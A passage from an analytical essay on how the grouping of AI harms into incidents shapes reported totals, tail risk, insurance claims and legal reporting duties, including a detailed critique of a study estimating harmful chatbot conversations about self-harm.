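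Treating a release as the event also requires estimating how many of the harms would have happened anyway, which is rarely necessary with refunds. Suppose 300 users are harmed during a faulty release, but 240 would have been harmed in the same period with the old version. The release caused only 60 additional harms, so a forecaster who assigns all 300 to it makes the event five times too large. A developer could estimate the difference from its logs, but someone working from a database of news reports usually can't.

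When estimating bad years, it is best to group harms by the cause that makes them occur together. After a faulty update, that cause is probably the release. If a company connects a sound model to the wrong medical records, the cause is the deployer's decision. When unrelated people misuse a model independently, it may be reasonable to count each act separately, unless a new capability or a weakened safeguard made the misuse possible for all of them at once. These judgements are defensible, but two careful analysts could easily disagree, especially if they make them after seeing the harm.

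### Who gains from each choice

The parties involved see different parts of the chain, so they can favour different originating events in good faith. A developer has logs of what users typed and may sincerely attribute many harms to those requests. Treating each user's act as a separate event also keeps every event small, which could keep the developer below a legal reporting threshold. But a developer that wants a short list of incidents benefits from a single entry for each release.

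Campaigners often hear from victims directly. Counting each harm separately includes every victim in the total and produces a large number of incidents. Grouping is more useful when campaigners want to show that one company can cause a disaster, because 10,000 harms with a single cause look like a catastrophe rather than ordinary accidents.

For insurers, the effect of grouping losses depends on the contract. Suppose a faulty model update costs 200 insured companies $2 million each. If their policies exclude widespread incidents, the insurer owes nothing when the losses count as one event and up to $400 million when they count as 200. If the policies have no such exclusion, the insurer may still want the losses to count as one event so that it can claim on its own reinsurance. If that reinsurance has a deductible of $50 million per event, the reinsurer would owe up to $350 million for one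 event but nothing for 200 events of $2 million each.

When an exclusion applies, insured companies have the opposite interest, and so do developers that want their customers to be able to buy cover. A broad view of what counts as one widespread incident would leave less of the risk insured. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, argues for government measures to build a stronger market for AI insurance.

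A regulator that groups harms by model can spot a pattern that no single complaint reveals and demand one correction from the developer. Grouping can also bring more cases above the legal thresholds at which the regulator has power to act. But separate reports help a regulator get early warnings, because a faulty model may have been in use for months by the time anyone can show that 50 injuries had a common cause.

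## Reporting AI harms so that the result does not hang on one grouping

A report on AI harms should include some figures that do not depend on the grouping rule. Mengesha and colleagues' study of chatbots and self-harm is a useful test because it measures one problem in several ways, with very different results.

They start with a fixed question format called SORT, which has four parts:

- Subject: who or what is at risk
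- Opportunity: what exposes them to the harm
- Risk event: the harm to count
- Timeframe: the period to cover

For chatbots, the subject is conversations between US users and AI systems, and the opportunity is a user seeking support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is a conversation in which the system encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them. The timeframe is a calendar year. An analyst who fills in this format has to choose the unit before counting, in this case a conversation rather than a death, a user or a news story.

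| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 as a multiple of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| Harms assessed within those incidents | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | about 5,000 to 55,000 |
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | about 10 |
| Individual cases in the OECD entries, without duplicates and composite stories | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Estimated relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
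| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Harmful conversations as a share of relevant ones | 60% | 33% | about 0.55 |

A composite story combines several cases or describes a general pattern. Someone could use this table to report that the problem had grown tenfold, grown by two-thirds, or shrunk by almost half.

### Why the figures disagree

Grouping explains much of the gap between the 77 OECD entries and the three cases. The OECD's *Lawsuits Allege ChatGPT Encouraged Suicides, Leading to Harm and Legal Action* (2025), dated 6 November, covers lawsuits by several families in the US and Canada. Five days later, the OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits Over ChatGPT's Role in Suicides and Mental Health Crises* (2025) covered seven lawsuits in California, apparently part of the same wave. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Suicides and Mental Health Harms Among U.S. Youth*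 (2025), dated between the two, draws partly on an article about calls for chatbots to check users' ages. These entries overlap, but each also covers harm to several people.

Removing duplicates corrects the overcount, but removing composite stories can leave out people who appear only in those stories. The cleaned OECD entries for 2025 contain four harms in three cases, which may be too few, given that the seven California lawsuits allege multiple suicides and other mental health crises.

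Grouping explains little of the gap between a handful of cases and millions of conversations. The question includes every conversation in which a chatbot fails to discourage suicidal thoughts, even if the user is not physically harmed. Journalists mostly hear about the conversations that end in a death or a lawsuit. So part of the gap comes from the definition of harm and part from news coverage, and the study's figures can't separate the two.

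Coverage also differs between the databases. The AIID matches include two individual cases in 2024 and six in 2025, while the cleaned OECD entries include one and three. News reports can be slow to appear. Abraham and colleagues found an average reporting delay of 170 days for autonomous-vehicle incidents. If chatbot cases take as long to be reported, a count for 2025 made in spring 2026 will be too low.

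The rise from two individual cases to six is probably the fairest comparison within the AIID, but it is weak evidence of a trend. Under the study's procedure, the software should abstain if either year has fewer than three matching incidents, and 2024 has two.

### The two records behind the jump

Two composite records account for the jump from two harms to at least 10,000. Mengesha and colleagues don't give record numbers, but their descriptions fit two entries in the database.

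The AI Incident Database's *Incident 975* (2025) is about at least 10,000 chatbots that allegedly promote eating disorders, self-harm and the sexualisation of minors. Its only source is CyberScoop's *Anorexia coaches, self-harm buddies and sexualized minors* (2025), an article about research by the firm Graphika. According to the article, Graphika found at least 10,000 chatbots advertised as sexualised characters who appear to be minors. The article gives no number for self-harm characters, which were a separate category.

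This record probably accounts for nearly all of the low end of the study's range, which is 10,014. If so, the software recorded a count of sexualised chatbots as a count of harmful conversations about self-harm.

The other is the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1253* (2025), based on estimates that OpenAI published in October 2025. Its description refers to hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT users who each week show signs of mania, psychosis, suicidal thoughts or emotional dependence. But the chatbot may not have caused these signs, and it may have responded well to them.

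WIRED's *OpenAI Says Hundreds of Thousands of ChatGPT Users May Show Signs* (2025), which editors attached to the same record, gives a separate figure of about 1.2 million users a week worldwide for suicidal thoughts. If 18% of them are American, as the study assumes, that is over 200,000 Americans a week. The top of the study's range for all 12 incidents is about half that number for a whole year. The software may have missed the larger number because, by default, it reads only an incident's title, description and list of parties.

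Adding up records can also count a person twice. The AI Incident Database's page for the group *ChatGPT users experiencing suicidal ideation* lists the case of a 16-year-old boy who died in April 2025. Incident 1253 lists the same group as harmed and mentions people who died after long conversations with ChatGPT, and he may be one of them.

Mengesha and colleagues use the harms found in a database as a lower bound for their main estimate, since the true number can't be lower than the recorded number. That reasoning fails if the database counts something other than the harms being estimated. The error makes almost no difference here because the main estimate is in the millions, but it could matter for other harms. For deepfake investment scams, 21 matching incidents in 2025 involved between 23 and 970,166 victims. The researchers sensibly declined to classify that trend.

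### How the estimate reaches millions

The estimate of harmful conversations does not use incident records at all. It has four steps:

1. Take ChatGPT's weekly users: 140 million in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and about 850 million in December 2025. Fill in the other months along straight lines.
2. Keep the 18% who are in the US, then scale up for other chatbots, using ChatGPT's share of web traffic. This gives about 34 million weekly US users at the start and 243 million at the end.
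3. Assume that 0.15% of them have a relevant conversation each week. This gives about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
4. Assume that the chatbot responds badly in 60% of these conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

OpenAI estimated the 0.15% for ChatGPT in autumn 2025 (*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025), but the study applies it to every chatbot over two years. The figure covers users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, not quite the same group as users who seek support. The method counts one conversation per user per week, so it misses second conversations and counts twice any conversation that runs into the next week. OpenAI warns that its detection produces false positives and that small changes in method can change the result considerably.

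The failure rates in step 4 are more doubtful. They come from OpenAI's tests on conversations that the company selected because they were likely to produce bad answers, and OpenAI states that the rates do not represent average use. Mengesha and colleagues discuss several problems with these rates but not this one. If chatbots failed a tenth as often in ordinary conversations, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000 instead of 2.4 million and 4 million.

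Even for one model, the failure rate depends on what the tester counts as a failure. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that about 13% of the August 2025 model's answers were disallowed in one self-harm test and 20% in another. In a third test, described in another OpenAI post, 23% of answers fell short of the desired behaviour.

The trend is more reliable than the totals. Each year's total of harmful conversations is the number of relevant conversations multiplied by the failure rate, so most errors in user numbers cancel out when one year's total is divided by the other's. Any exaggeration of failures in the tests also cancels out if it is by the same factor in both years. The fall to 0.55 therefore depends mainly on how much the chatbots improved.

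OpenAI's own evidence on how far the failure rate fell is mixed. In the study, the rate dropped from 60% to 8%, a reduction of 87%. But clinicians who compared the October 2025 model with the older GPT-4o found only 52% fewer undesired answers about self-harm and suicide. If the failure rate had fallen by 52% from August onwards, the 2025 total would be about 5.2 million, and harm per relevant conversation would still have fallen, but only to about 0.7 of its 2024 level.

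The estimated yearly total also rose by two-thirds in 2025, even though, under the study's own assumptions, harm was falling fast by the end of that year. Recalculating the estimate month by month gives about 130,000 harmful conversations in January 2024, about 600,000 in July 2025 and about 130,000 again in December 2025. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a period.

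They label the trend "mitigating", meaning that exposure rose while harm per exposure fell. They give this label a weight of 59%, against 32% for "unclassifiable" and 10% for "escalating", where both rise. These weights assume that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. With those margins, the 95% range for the 0.55 is about 0.18 to 1.7, which includes a substantial increase. The range is probably too wide, because the method treats the errors as independent when many of them are shared between the two years.

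The method works better for autonomous vehicles, because US rules require companies to report certain crashes. Reports of injury or property damage rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but the estimated distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles, so reports per mile fell by about 42%. Some double counting is still possible, because two companies can report the same crash.

### Which measures survive regrouping

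An invented dataset shows which figures depend on the grouping rule. Suppose chatbots harm 1,000 people in a year, once each, in the course of 2 million relevant conversations. An analyst can group the harms in three ways:

- By person, there are 1,000 events of one harm each.
- By deployer, there are 50 events, one for each company that offered the chatbot. The four largest contain 200, 120, 80 and 60 harms. Two companies have 40 each, four have 25, eight have 15, twelve have 10 and twenty have 6.
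- By model release, there are five events, of 600, 200, 100, 60 and 40 harms.

| Measure | By person | By deployer | By model release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total people harmed | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People harmed per million conversations | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Number of incidents | 1,000 | 50 | 5 |
| Incidents per million conversations | 500 | 25 | 2.5 |
| Average people per incident | 1 | 20 | 200 |
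| Largest incident | 1 | 200 | 600 |
| Estimated tail exponent | none | 1.46 | 0.89 |
| People harmed in the worst year in a thousand | about 1,100 | about 2,000 | about 3,700 |

Regrouping moves people from one event to another, so it can't change the total number of people harmed or the rate per conversation. Every other figure in the table changes. The count of incidents still varies 200-fold across groupings, even when divided by exposure.

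The tail exponents come from the maximum likelihood formula, with the smallest event as the minimum. Grouping by person gives no exponent because every event is the same size. An exponent of 1.46 implies a finite average event size, and one of 0.89 implies an infinite one, although both describe the same 1,000 people. Software would report the 0.89 estimate, but it is nearly worthless because it comes from five releases and has an approximate 95% range of 0.11 to 1.66.

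The estimate in the last row reuses the recorded event sizes and yearly rate rather than relying on a fitted curve. If harms cluster by release, as they would after a faulty update, 3,700 is the most realistic of the three estimates.

Trends can mislead in the same way. If the number of harms doubled next year but they still came from five releases, a count by release would not change.

The total number of harms stays the same across groupings only if each harm is counted once. If 150 of the 1,000 harms were recorded under both a campaign and an event within it, a researcher who added up the harms in each record would get 1,150.

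A minimum size for recording an event also makes the total depend on grouping. If the analyst left out events affecting fewer than ten people, the total would be 1,000 when grouped by release, 880 by deployer and zero by person. Banks that ignore losses below €20,000 have the same problem with small refunds.

The total and the rate also do not show how bad a single failure can be. A thousand unrelated accidents that each harm one person produce the same total and rate as one faulty release that harms a thousand people. Someone who wants to know whether chatbots are becoming safer to use can rely mostly on the rate, but an insurer worried about a mass failure also needs the sizes of the events, and so must choose a grouping rule.

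### Storing harms and publishing the rule

A database can postpone the choice by storing each harm once, under its own number, with links to several possible causes. For one hospital admission after bad advice from a pharmacy's chatbot, the links might look like this:

| Possible cause | Link | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| User's act | Asked about the dose of a painkiller | Certain |
| Deployer | The pharmacy chain | Certain |
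| Model release | The supplier's March update | Probable |
| Outside attack | None known | Low |

An analyst can then group by any row and get a different set of events without re-reading the sources. The same links provide the data for a model that separates causes from harms, and they let an editor correct one cause later without rewriting the rest of the record.

Reports should list estimates of how many people a problem affects in a separate table from individual cases, and give each estimate's unit, population and period. OpenAI's weekly percentage and Graphika's count of chatbots belong in that table. In the self-harm study, this separation alone would have prevented the jump to 10,000.

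The analyst should publish the grouping rule before counting anything. Otherwise it is too easy to settle on whichever rule gives the more striking answer. The rule should state:

- which cause defines an event, and how long one event can last
- whether later lawsuits and investigations belong to the original event
- what happens to harms whose cause is unknown
- how to treat composite stories

Allmendinger and colleagues did part of this in their study of AI incidents and company filings. They wrote the rules for coding risks before applying them and released them with the data. The SORT format also helps because it fixes the harm and the period, but it doesn't determine which harms make up one event.

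The publication should also give the date of the data. Atherton and McGregor warn that when editors merge two names for the same company, the AIID's counts for that company can change without any new incident.

Readers may see only the headline figure, so the grouping rule needs to appear right next to it. Abraham and colleagues give the example of an informal AIID blog post that called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, a Guardian headline presented the post as a "study" that had found such fraud happening on an industrial scale.

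### Reporting under two rules

Reports should give results under at least two grouping rules, ideally one narrow and one broad. For many AI harms, grouping by deployer and by model release would be reasonable. If the number of events rises when grouped by deployer but falls when grouped by release, this could mean that fewer failures are each reaching more companies.

Allmendinger and colleagues show how informative it can be to report a result under several groupings, although they varied the categories of risk and not the boundaries of incidents. With 24 categories, half of the incidents involved a type of risk that the company had never disclosed. That share fell to 42% with seven broad categories, and to 26% when any disclosed AI harm counted as a match. The finding therefore weakens under broader definitions but does not disappear.

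A report should also list how many harms each event contains. In the invented dataset, the largest event makes up 20% of the harm when grouped by deployer and 60% when grouped by release. These shares are far more informative than the averages. The software in the self-harm study already assigns a range of harms to each incident, and a table of those 12 ranges would have made it obvious that two records accounted for almost all the harms.

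### The cost of better records

This takes more work than counting news stories. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that evaluating one monitoring question takes an hour or two, and 35 of the 44 professionals they surveyed said they would have the time. Linking every harm to its possible causes would take much longer, and nobody could do it by hand for millions of conversations. A company could link all the deaths and serious injuries it knows of to their possible causes, do the same for a random sample of the other harms, and estimate the totals from the sample.

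Language models could do some of the sorting. In a small test, human raters and the study's software judged which chatbot incidents matched, and the software agreed with the raters at least as well as the raters agreed with each other. But the researchers did not report agreement on the number of harms in each incident, which was the difficulty with the two composite records.

Privacy is a harder problem. Atherton and McGregor advise editors to describe victims by group where a name adds nothing, and researchers not to identify private individuals just because a source names them. But a date, company, model release and cause of death can together identify an unnamed person. Removing duplicates across databases also requires enough detail to tell that two records describe the same person.

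A trusted body could hold the linked records and publish only totals and event sizes. Outsiders could not then test a new grouping rule themselves, so that body would have to run the calculation for them. This restriction would be reasonable for deaths and self-harm, but less necessary for financial losses.

Many records will lack a known cause. Suppose nobody can identify the release behind 300 of the 1,000 hypothetical harms, and the other 700 still come from five releases. Grouping by release could give as few as five events, if the 300 harms all came from those five releases, or as many as 305, if each came from a separate release, while the number of harms stays at 1,000. A report should give the range of possible event counts and the share of harms with no known cause, because leaving those harms out would make the grouping look more certain than it is.

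Companies hold much of the missing information, but the risk of lawsuits gives them a reason not to write it down. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, McGregor (2026) points out that governments have their own interest in recording failures because they use AI systems extensively. A government department could start by linking harms to causes in its own systems, without waiting for developers to agree.

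### One trigger for the law

A law has to specify the grouping rule, because a company needs to know whether it has to file a report. Suppose the law requires a report when one event harms more than 50 people. In the invented dataset, no event qualifies when harms are grouped by person. Grouping by deployer gives four qualifying events that cover 460 people in total, while grouping by release also gives four, but they cover 960.

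Legislators can choose one grouping rule for the duty to report and still ask for statistics under several. Developers can sensibly group harms by model release, because they decide when to publish and withdraw each release, while a company that deploys the model could report harms from its own product. Neither will be certain of the cause at first, so the duty should begin once the harms plausibly linked to one release or product pass the threshold. The duty should remain even if the event is later split.
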